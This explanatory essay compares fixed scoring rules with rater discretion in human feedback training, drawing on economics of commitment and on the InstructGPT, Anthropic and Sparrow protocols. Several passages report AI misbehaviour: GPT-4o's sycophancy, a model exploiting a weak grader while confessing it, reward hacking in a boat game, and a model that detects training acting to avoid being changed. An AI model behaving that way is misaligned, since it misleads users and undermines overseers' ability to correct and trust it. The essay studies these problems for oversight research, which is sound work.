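# Fixed scoring rules and rater discretion in human feedback on AI outputs

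## How human ratings train a model, and what a rating rule can fix in advance

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on human judgement late in training. A model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. People then compare or score its outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is most useful where no program can check the answer. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether an explanation is clear or advice is tactful.

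A developer can write a scoring rule before anyone sees the outputs and require raters to follow it, let raters judge each output for themselves, or set a rule that leaves them some discretion. This choice affects how fairly an output is scored. It also affects what the model later produces, because the model trains on the scores.

### From a judgement to a changed model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each step in training OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which contractors had written.

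In the simplest case, a rater reads a prompt and two outputs and marks the better one. OpenAI's raters instead ranked four to nine outputs at a time. Every pair in a ranking counts as one comparison, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

People cannot rate every output that a model produces during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, links these numbers to the raters' choices:

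P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will pick A 73 times in 100. The penalty in training is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training then adjusts r(A) and r(B) to make that choice more probable. The gradient that drives this adjustment is larger when the choice was less expected, with a size of 0.73 if the rater picked B and 0.27 if the rater picked A.

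The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the reward gap from raters' choices. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the gap that fits best is 1. If 99 in 100 choose A, it is about 4.6. The gap depends on how consistently raters choose A, so a wide gap need not mean that A is much better. If a rule required raters always to prefer the shorter of two equally good answers, applying it faithfully would produce a large difference in reward between them.

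Reducing a rater's judgment to that one number loses a lot of information. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says the number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with the effects of the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. Even the strength of a preference is often lost. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, mark how strongly they preferred an output, but then dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. Raters' reasons are never recorded, so two raters who pick A for opposite reasons leave identical data. A scoring rule can therefore influence a model of this kind only by changing which output wins, and how reliably.

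In the last step the reward model stands in for the rater. For InstructGPT the developers drew on about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The model answered, the reward model scored the answer, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of answers that scored well. For a prompt x and an output y, the quantity that training pushes up is, in its basic form,

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

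Here π is the probability the model now gives to the output, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. An output that has become ten times as likely receives a penalty of about 2.3β. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty because a model trained too hard against a reward model starts to gain reward from the reward model's mistakes.

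In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other raters. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which suggests that a reward model matches a rater's choices about as often as another rater does.

### Commitment and discretion

Commitment means fixing the scoring rule before anyone sees the outputs and applying it even where another score would later seem better. A developer has not committed to a rule if they write the criteria for a batch of outputs after reading it, or if their raters may set the rule aside when they dislike the result.

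Discretion is the room a rater has to choose the score after seeing the output. In principle, one could measure it by counting the scores the instructions allow for that output. It ranges from none, when they allow only one score, to full, when they allow any score on the scale. Under limited discretion, the rater chooses within bounds set in advance. Under partial commitment, the fixed rule determines the score with some probability, and otherwise the rater uses judgement.

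*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) defines discretion similarly, as the latitude raters have to decide which output is better, given the goals and principles of the training. It compares raters to judges, who must also apply broad principles to cases that nobody foresaw. In one example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Three principles apply (be accurate, refer people to experts, reduce the patient's anxiety), and which response wins depends on how the rater ranks them. A list of good principles with no order of priority therefore leaves the choice to the rater when the principles conflict.

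Commitment to a rule is different from the rule's precision. A rule is precise if two raters who apply it in good faith will reach the same score. "Choose the more helpful response" can bind every rater, so that nobody may choose the less helpful response for being funnier, and still leave most of the decision to the rater's judgment. A detailed points list may determine nearly every score, but it binds nobody if raters can overrule the total. Raters can therefore gain discretion from permission to depart from the rule or from vagueness in the rule itself, and a developer who removes one source may leave the other.

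Whether a rule is public is separate from whether it is binding. A developer can keep a rule secret and follow it exactly, or publish it and ignore it. According to Lambert, people outside a laboratory normally never see the instructions that it agrees with its rating vendor. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to confirm that a rule was binding.

### Four things a rule can fix

The most obvious thing a rule can fix in advance is the criteria, meaning the qualities that count. A rule may name one ("helpful") or dozens. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points, whereas a holistic judgement is a single overall score or preference that isn't built up from parts. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first had raters mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the text might be used, and replaced it with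 narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class.

A scoring rule needs a way to combine its criteria, such as weights, and this can matter as much as the criteria themselves. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which presents a benchmark of hard instructions, counts a task as passed only if the output meets every criterion. Under that rule, the best model on the benchmark's June 2026 leaderboard passed 40.4% of tasks. The same outputs would score considerably higher under a rule that gave partial credit.

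Ratings can also depend on the evidence raters see. Bai and colleagues did not expect their raters to check facts much, and found that raters often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. DeepMind, by contrast, gave raters evidence to check when they rated Sparrow, a dialogue model that could search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) displayed the passage the model had retrieved next to its answer, so that raters could compare them. Two developers could use the same criterion, "is it correct?", and get quite different labels depending on what they show raters.

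A rule can also fix the order in which raters make their judgements. InstructGPT's raters scored each output on its own from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it before ranking all the outputs together. Sparrow's raters had to say whether the model should search the web before they saw any of its possible responses. This committed them to an answer, so they could not later decide that a search was unnecessary because the response written without one read well.

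### A worked case: the missing interval

In an invented example, a patient writes that a doctor has prescribed a new medicine, mentions another medicine they already take, and asks how to take the new one. The developer writes a ten-point rubric before any output exists. Answer A doesn't say how many hours to wait between doses, but it correctly warns that the two medicines interact dangerously, which nobody thought to put in the rubric. Answer B gives the interval but doesn't mention the interaction.

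| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| States the dose (4 points) | 4 | 4 |
| States the interval between doses (3 points) | 0 | 3 |
| Explains when to call a doctor (2 points) | 2 | 2 |
| Uses plain language (1 point) | 1 | 1 |
| Rubric total | 7 | 10 |
| Holistic score out of 10, from a rater who knows the interaction | 8 | 3 |

B wins under the rubric, and A wins under holistic judgement. If the reward model initially gives both responses the same score, the two labels shift the gap between their scores by the same amount in opposite directions. Over many such cases, a model trained on the rubric's labels would learn to recite intervals, while one trained on holistic labels would learn to look for interactions.

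On these facts, the holistic rater judges better, since the warning may prevent serious harm and the patient can find the interval on the packet. But that depends on the rater knowing about the interaction. A rater who doesn't could be just as impressed by a confident warning about an interaction that does not exist, and would then reward the model for inventing one. The rubric's failure is at least visible, and the developer can fix it by adding a criterion on interactions for the next round. Adding it for this round, after reading answer A, would be using discretion, even though the result would look like a rubric.

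### Two relations between principal and agent

In economics, a principal is a party that wants something done, and an agent is the party that does it, with its own aims or private information. Human feedback involves two such pairs. In the first, the developer is the principal and the rater is the agent. The developer wants careful judgements but receives only labels, and only the rater knows how much care went into them. In the second, the rater is the principal and the model in training is the agent, with the reward model standing in for the rater. The rater sees the model's output but may be unable to tell whether it is right.

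The same scoring rule is used both to supervise raters and to train the model, and a feature that helps with one can harm the other. A checklist makes careless raters easier to catch, but it also determines exactly which features of an output earn points, whether or not the output is any good.

*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls systematic error by raters "a mechanism design problem". Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules under which people with private information and their own aims still produce the result the designer wants. The agenda assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory establish, and that the model knows more about the task than its raters do. Its questions include whether to weight ratings by the rater's confidence, whether raters should confer first, and whether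 giving them more time to reflect improves the training signal enough to justify collecting fewer ratings. None of its eight sub-problems is explicitly about whether to bind raters to a fixed scoring rule, though the question clearly fits the framing.

A companion page, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, models alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) as a game between a human principal and an AI agent. It notes that the analogy is imperfect because most economic models take the agent's preferences as given and let the principal only offer terms, while a developer can use reinforcement learning to change what the AI tends to do. UK AISI now funds a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on mechanism and information design for AI.

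### Three protocols from 2022

Three projects that published their methods within about six months of each other in 2022 gave raters very different amounts of discretion.

Anthropic left the most to its raters' judgment. Bai and colleagues told raters to pick the more helpful and honest of two responses or, when the raters were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. They added that lying isn't helpful, and otherwise let raters interpret the words. They selected raters by spot-checking their writing, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They bet that a large, varied set of intuitive choices would be worth as much as a smaller, heavily checked one. The company's researchers and these raters agreed about 63% of the time on average, which Bai and colleagues call poor. On the same sample of some 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers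 slightly more often than the raters did. One plausible reason is that a reward model learns from many people, so some of their individual quirks cancel out.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI screened about 40 contractors, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For the final evaluations, the instructions ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. The exception was an output that was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not on a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. Even so, the instructions ended by telling raters to use their best judgement. The ratings used to train the model had prioritised helpfulness, because the alternative required design decisions that the team put off. Those ratings therefore reflected priorities that the developers did not endorse, since they said that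 they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness. The instructions also changed during the project, so they committed the developers only loosely.

The gap between OpenAI's 72.6% agreement and Anthropic's 63% does not show that the written instructions raised agreement. OpenAI compared raters with other raters, while Anthropic compared raters with researchers, and the prompts and the selection of raters also differed.

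DeepMind had people judge rule-breaking and overall quality separately when training Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 short rules for the model, such as bans on threatening statements and financial advice. A participant received one rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and reported whether it had. In another task, raters chose the best of several responses. Each kind of data trained its own reward model. The developers averaged the scores for all the rules, scaled the result and the preference score to a comparable range, and added them. Raters could thus use their own judgement to choose the best response, but they did not decide how the two scores were weighted.

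Under this scheme, the final model broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. Training on preferences alone had made responses more popular but also increased violations, so the separate rule judgements evidently carried information that overall preference did not. Raters still disagreed over whether a given conversation broke a rule, and many of those who chose between responses had never worked on the rule task, so they may have picked rule-breaking answers without knowing it.

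### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Commercial practice since then is harder to describe. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the later stages of training. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, but he points out that the links from such a document to the raters' data, and from that data to the model, are largely unaudited.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. An article on DeepLearning.AI's site, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, reports that OpenAI blamed overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened the influence of other reward models. Testers had instructions to check tone and style,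 but none about sycophancy. Some sensed that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of good results with users. The episode is mixed evidence on rater discretion. Thumbs-up ratings, which are about as discretionary as a rating can be, helped cause the problem, but the testers' unprompted unease was also discretionary and came closest to a warning.

Research published in 2026 leans towards rubrics, and there is enough of it for a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). For *ARISE-RL* (2026), six experts in travel planning and academic research wrote rubrics from a common handbook, which required each item to be a single, independently verifiable assertion with an explicit condition for passing. Under the method in *APTER* (2026), experts may revise the criteria between training runs but not during one. Some of this work uses rubric scores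 directly as the reward in training. *Rubricon* (2026) does so with prompts from the medical benchmark HealthBench, using a language model to apply the rubric to each output. Where developers work this way, people write and approve the criteria but need not look at individual answers. These papers don't show how far the largest laboratories have moved in the same direction.

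## The case for fixing the scoring rule before outputs are seen

A developer might bind raters to a rule because it doesn't trust them to be careful or fair. Economists have a more general argument for fixing a rule in advance, which applies even to a careful, fair and well-informed judge. Whoever makes the outputs adapts to how the judge scores them, so a judge who gives every output the score it deserves can still get worse outputs than a fixed rule would have produced.

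### Time inconsistency

Discretion once seemed to offer everything a rule did, plus flexibility. As the economist Stanley Fischer noted in 1988, an official with discretion could always adopt whatever good policy a rule would have prescribed.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed the flaw in this reasoning. People act on what they expect officials to do later, so an official who always does what is best in the current situation will keep facing situations that people created because they expected that response.

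One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses, but where the government should put up dams and levees if houses are already there. If people were sure the government would never build the dams, they would live elsewhere. But they know the government will protect any houses there, so they build on the plain and the government pays for the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public does best if anyone may copy it, but inventors who expect this have less reason to invent.

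Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that is best beforehand stops looking best when the time comes to carry it out. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version, people make choices x₁ and then x₂, the government sets a policy π₂ in the second period, and S measures how well society does. An official with discretion treats x₁ as settled and picks the π₂ that makes S as large as possible. The best plan also takes account of this term:

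(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The part before the multiplication sign measures how much people's early choices respond to the policy they expect. The part in brackets measures how much those choices matter to society, both directly and through what people do later. Discretion gives the best result only if one of the two is zero.

Their main application is inflation. Officials can lower unemployment for a time by letting prices rise faster than people expected. People learn to expect this, so inflation ends up high and unemployment is no lower than it would have been with stable prices. This happens even when officials understand the economy and think about the future, because they have no way to bind the officials who come after them. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, calls the result surprising because it arises even in a society of identical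 households, where there is no clash of interests.

Suppose two summaries of a long document both skip an appendix, but only one includes a note saying so. A rater who reads the note knows that summary is incomplete and marks it down, while the other looks complete and scores well. The rater has used the available evidence sensibly both times, but a model trained on many such scores will learn to leave out the note. A rule against deducting points for admitted gaps would preserve the notes, though some scores would look too generous.

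The argument for a fixed rule has six premises:

1. The developer and the raters want the same qualities in the outputs.
2. A rater scores an output after it exists, so the score cannot improve that output.
3. Scores affect later outputs.
4. For some outputs, the score that best fits the output differs from the score that would do most to improve later ones.
5. A rater with discretion gives the score that best fits the output.
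6. The developer can work out in advance which scores would improve later outputs, and can make sure that outputs get them.

If all six are true, a suitable fixed rule leads to better outputs than discretion does. This argument doesn't depend on fixed criteria making individual ratings more accurate, which is a separate question for experiments.

The people who build houses in Kydland and Prescott's examples look ahead, but a model in training need not expect anything for scores to affect its later outputs. The training algorithm simply raises the probability of whatever scored well. Experiments would have to show whether models also respond to a promise as such. UK AISI adds that an AI that detects it is in training may act to avoid being changed, and its behaviour would then be a poor guide to what the scores had taught it.

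The premise about raters is more doubtful, because a thoughtful rater could reward the note on purpose to improve later outputs, and would then need no rule. But this would take unusual discipline. The rater can see the gap in the summary, and would have to keep giving scores that look wrong for an effect no single rater can see, since one label among tens of thousands hardly changes a model.

### Giving a gameable measure less weight

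*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that time inconsistency affects a judge who cares only about accurate scores, as well as one who is trying to encourage good work.

A judge may have to estimate something hidden from a measure that agents can inflate. A search engine, for example, uses a web page's text and metadata to estimate how useful the page is. Some site owners are better than others at search engine optimisation, so a page that scores well may be useful or may have a skilled owner. As the ranking depends more on the measure, owners inflate it more, and it reveals less about how useful the page is.

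A toy example, with parameter values that Frankel and Kartik also use, gives a sense of the size of the effect. Let q be an output's true quality and g the agent's gaming ability, meaning how much it inflates the measure when there is something to gain. The two are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The judge observes x and awards a score of βx, where β is the weight on the measure. The agent responds to that weight:

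x = q + βg

If β is zero, nobody games and x equals q. The average squared difference between score and quality is

E[(βx − q)²] = (1 − β)² + β⁴

The term (1 − β)² is the error from giving real quality too little credit, and β⁴ is the error from gaming that gets into the score.

A naive judge sees that x matches quality perfectly when nothing depends on it, and sets β to 1. Agents then game x, and the error rises to 1. The judge could have done as well by ignoring x and giving every output the same score.

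A judge with discretion looks at the new data and picks the weight that fits them best, which is Cov(x, q)/Var(x), or 1/(1 + β²). Starting from 1, the judge moves to 0.5. Agents now game less, so x becomes more reliable and the judge raises the weight to 0.8. The next steps are 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68, where β = 1/(1 + β²) and the judge has no reason to change it. The error there is 0.318. Kydland and Prescott describe policymakers who re-estimate and adjust in the same way. In most of their examples the process settled on an inferior policy, and in some it never settled.

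A judge who can commit to a weight β chooses it to minimise the error, (1 − β)² + β⁴, taking into account how the weight affects the agents. The best weight is about 0.59, the solution to 2β³ + β = 1. The error is then 0.289, which is 9% lower than without commitment.

Keeping to the weight of 0.59 is hard because agents now game less, so the weight that best fits their outputs is 0.74. When an output arrives with x = 1, the judge has to award 0.59 while knowing that 0.74 is a better estimate of its quality. But if agents expected the judge to switch to the better estimate, they would game more, and the weight would drift back to 0.68.

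| | Judge with discretion | Committed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the measure | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Weight that fits best afterwards | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Error because gaming obscures quality | 0.318 | 0.258 |
| Error from underusing the measure | 0 | 0.031 |
| Total error | 0.318 | 0.289 |

The judge gains from lowering the weight slightly from 0.68. That weight already fits the data best, so a small change barely reduces accuracy, while even a small reduction in gaming helps. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight to commit to is always lower than the weight a judge with discretion settles on, provided that the score is a constant plus a fixed multiple of the measure. They present this as a qualitative point and do not claim to capture the details of any one application.

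The damage comes from differences in gaming ability. If every answer contained the same amount of padding, a judge could subtract it. The damage is worst when the best gamers produce the poorest outputs. Frankel and Kartik suggest this may be true of online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In their model's most extreme cases, a judge with discretion does barely better than one who ignores the measure, while one who commits to a rule in advance comes close to perfect accuracy. Language models may have a similar problem if they pad their answers most when they know least.

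The result can also reverse, so that the best committed weight is higher than the discretionary one. In the toy example, this happens once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the judge wants to measure. A college, for instance, might want to admit students who are good at preparing for tests, because the same skill helps them in later courses. The reversal can also happen if the judge values what agents do to raise the measure. A developer may be glad that a coding model writes more tests in order to score well, as long as the tests are useful.

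Most rubrics have several criteria, and Frankel and Kartik expect the best rule to reduce the weight most on the measures that are easiest to manipulate. A rubric for medical answers might therefore give few points for the number of sources cited, which a model can increase without improving its advice, and more for stating the correct dose. Raters who see a well-referenced answer might reasonably feel that its sources deserve more credit.

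### The value of not looking

A judge who has promised to underuse some evidence has to resist it every time, so it may be easier never to see it. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that when information about an agent's performance becomes cheaper, the principal may find it harder to commit to threats. Better information can therefore weaken the agent's incentives and leave the principal worse off.

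Suppose an employer threatens to drop a contractor who delivers late. If the employer can easily find out why a delivery was late, it will be tempted to keep a good contractor who had bad luck. Contractors who know this have less reason to hurry. An employer who sees only the delivery date has no grounds for an exception, so the threat is believable.

For ratings, this is a reason to hide evidence from raters instead of asking them to disregard it. Raters can more easily ignore which model wrote an answer if they can't see its name. Crémer's principal learns something that makes it too lenient, but a principal can just as easily learn something that tempts it to punish after promising not to. OpenAI has adopted two practices that guard against this.

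### Confessions that do not cost the answer anything

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) described a way to train a model to report its own faults. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a confession. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

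A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and that reward applies only to the confession. If the model cheated on a test, admitting it can raise the confession's reward but doesn't affect the answer's.

OpenAI promises not to lower an answer's score because of what the model confesses, so it gives up useful evidence. A confession that the answer broke an instruction is a good reason to lower the answer's score, and anyone who read it would want to do so. But a model that lost reward for confessing would learn to stop confessing. OpenAI can still penalise a violation it discovers in some other way.

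Four OpenAI researchers, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line. Unlike a caller to a real tip line, the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep what it gained from the offence.

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but the first sentence, labelled 12, had 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

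On average across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Based on OpenAI's wording, this appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If the model broke an instruction in half of all cases, it would have concealed or missed about 9% of its violations.

In another experiment, OpenAI put more strain on the method by deliberately training both the answers and the confessions against a weak grader that the model could fool. Over training, the weak grader rated the answers higher while a stronger evaluator rated them lower. The confessions still became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is generally easier than inventing a consistent story that will get past a judge.

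This is encouraging evidence that a model can report honestly even when its grader is bad. It doesn't isolate the effect of the promise, because the model was also rewarded for honesty. Separating the two effects would require comparing this model with one that earned the same reward for honest confessions but lost reward on its answers when it confessed.

The experiment also shows a drawback of promising leniency, because the model kept exploiting the weak grader in its answers while accurately reporting this in its confessions. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. It calls the work a proof of concept, carried out with relatively little computation and data. Most of the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake, and a promise of leniency cannot produce a confession to an undetected mistake.

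In *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critic on the forum LessWrong agrees that honesty is probably the easiest course for current models but doubts that this will last. If a model claims that its answer is fine, checking the claim is as hard as checking the answer. The critic still expects confession training to help while models are bad at predicting which false statements they could get away with. That seems right, so the results with GPT-5 Thinking may not carry over to more capable models.

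### Graders that do not see the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend hiding this reasoning from automated graders. The general reason is that once reasoning affects the reward, training favours reasoning that scores well over reasoning that shows what the model is doing.

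The graders lose valuable evidence by not seeing the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. A grader who could read that reasoning would catch some cheating that the answer conceals. OpenAI still recommends penalising models that try to exploit their testing environments, but the graders have to recognise such attempts from other evidence.

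Both practices go further than the committed judge in Frankel and Kartik's model, who reduces the weight on a gameable measure but never to zero, since making some use of the evidence is better than making none. That judge uses the measure only to set the score. A developer can also use confessions and reasoning to monitor the AI model, and for that purpose wants them to be as informative as possible.

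To add this second use to the toy example, we can count the error from obscured quality, β²/(1 + β²), ten more times. The best weight then falls from 0.59 to about 0.09, which is still above zero. The case for exactly zero is practical. A developer can guarantee it by leaving the evidence out of the calculation, while a weight of 0.09 is harder to guarantee and easier to raise a little whenever the evidence looks persuasive.

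### Whether the promise will hold

One objection is that the developer will break its promise. Once the model has confessed, the developer can gain by using the confession. The officials Kydland and Prescott describe face the same temptation, and nothing prevents them from acting on it.

Unlike those officials, a developer can write the promise into the software that computes the reward. In OpenAI's confession training, the answer's reward doesn't depend on the confession, so nobody has to decide case by case whether to be lenient. A developer can similarly limit human raters' discretion by asking them only for the separate judgements and combining them with a formula, as DeepMind did with its scores for Sparrow.

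Fixing the scoring rule in advance guards against temptation much better than against mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several lapses at Anthropic (CoT stands for chain of thought). In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after discovering it.

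This happened without anyone at Anthropic having to be tempted, so a developer that relies on code to keep its promise needs to test the code. It could, for example, submit the same answer with two different confessions or chains of thought and confirm that the answer's reward stays the same. It would also have to watch for less direct influence. If the developer changes the training because it dislikes a model's reasoning, that reasoning has affected the model even though no grader saw it.

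Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who may receive access to source code and training data where their evaluations need it. One of them, Apollo Research, plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The assessors' access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, but it could be enough to establish whether a grader receives the chain of thought, since that depends on the code and data.

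### What ignoring evidence costs

Another objection is that a committed judge wastes valuable evidence. In the toy example, underusing the measure adds 0.031 to the judge's error, but the reduction in gaming removes 0.060, so commitment lowers the error by about 0.028 overall (the difference is due to rounding).

The balance depends on how strongly agents respond to the weight. If the measure becomes x = q + kβg, a larger k means more gaming at any given weight. The original example has k = 1.

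| Strength of gaming (k) | Weight with discretion | Committed weight | Error with discretion | Error with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.318 | 0.289 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.596 | 0.556 |

Committing to a scoring rule before seeing outputs helps little when models barely game the rule. A developer that can fix only some parts of the rule in advance would therefore gain most by fixing the weights on features that a model can easily inflate.

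These figures also depend on the judge knowing, before it fixes the weight, how strongly agents will game. Suppose the judge commits to 0.59 because it expects k to be 1, but the agents don't game at all. The error is then 0.168, while a judge with discretion would see that x matched quality, move the weight to 1 and make no error. Compared with discretion, committing to a weight raises the error in this case by about six times as much as it lowers the error when the guess is right.

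The toy example has only one kind of evidence, and the judge knows about it from the start. In the case of the missing interval, nobody had foreseen the drug warning, let alone decided that ignoring it would reduce gaming. The warning still earned no points, and leaving it out of the score did not benefit patients.

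## The case for leaving the score to the rater's judgement

Supporters of discretion argue that every scoring rule, however carefully it is drafted, has gaps like the rubric's failure to reward the drug warning. They also argue that a rule which is precise about some qualities draws effort away from the rest. A rater reading the finished output can see what the rule missed. Some economists add that a score is harder to game when nobody knows exactly how the judge will weigh different qualities.

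### Gaps in every rule

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward that a developer specifies for an AI system to a contract with a human worker. A complete contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every situation. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. Even a promise that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, omits exceptions that both parties intend. Neither means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

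Most of the reasons why contracts have gaps apply to rewards too:

| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | Systems have side effects that designers didn't foresee |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Design and engineering are costly |
| Courts cannot verify some facts | Developers don't know how to make a system learn some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The developer plans to revise the reward |
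| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The developer expects a third party to fill the gap |

OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard mistakes like this as routine, predictable and largely unavoidable.

Human contracts can have gaps and still work because people fill in the gaps. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. If the reward doesn't account for the vase, the robot will knock it over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it, because the contract has implied terms that come from law, custom and the worker's sense of shame. Adding "break nothing" to the robot's reward wouldn't solve the problem. The boxes might contain equipment that trauma patients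 need urgently, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or the patients might consider the vase sacred.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write about AI systems, not instructions for raters, but their argument also applies to those instructions. A rater with discretion can apply implied terms to an output. For example, a rater who knows that two medicines interact can see that a warning about it matters without a criterion that says so. This favours discretion only if outputs differ in important ways that the rule's author did not foresee, raters notice those differences, and their sense of what matters is close to the developer's. The last premise is the weakest, since raters often disagree with one another and with the developer's own staff.

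Lawyers make a related distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. After an accident, a court decides what reasonable care required on that road in that weather. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work each time someone applies them.

In a toy example, an expert needs five hours to write and test a criterion on drug interactions. Raters take one minute to judge the point with the criterion and three minutes without it, so the criterion saves time only if the point comes up in more than 150 outputs. A developer that collects tens of thousands of ratings will pass that number for common faults, but may never pass it for most of the unusual things that users ask about. Time isn't the only consideration, and a rare mistake about medicine may deserve a criterion even if raters hardly ever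 use it.

### Criteria that people find while grading

Two studies of people writing criteria suggest that more careful drafting alone would not enable them to foresee the outputs their rules will be applied to.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners try EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and turns them into automatic checks. It then asks the user to grade some outputs good or bad, and keeps the checks that match the user's grades. All nine participants used language models in real products. The researchers supplied the task, which was to have a language model extract the names of entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Participants could change the prompt, and they thought aloud as they worked, in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes.

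The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they only found out what their criteria were as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, began by failing any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

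Another participant noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag symbol from a tweet while others kept only the name, which raised a question about the criterion that the participant had not considered. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Two people chose to grade five to ten outputs before writing any criteria and found this useful, but it didn't stop the drift. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people judge outputs.

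That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people working for about an hour on a task that most of them had not chosen. The study also had no independent measure of quality, so it can't show whether the later criteria were better. When the participants changed "all" to "most", they may have realised that their first criterion was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit what the model produced. An advocate of fixed rules would call the second a failure of commitment. One participant had the opposite problem, twice giving a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades.

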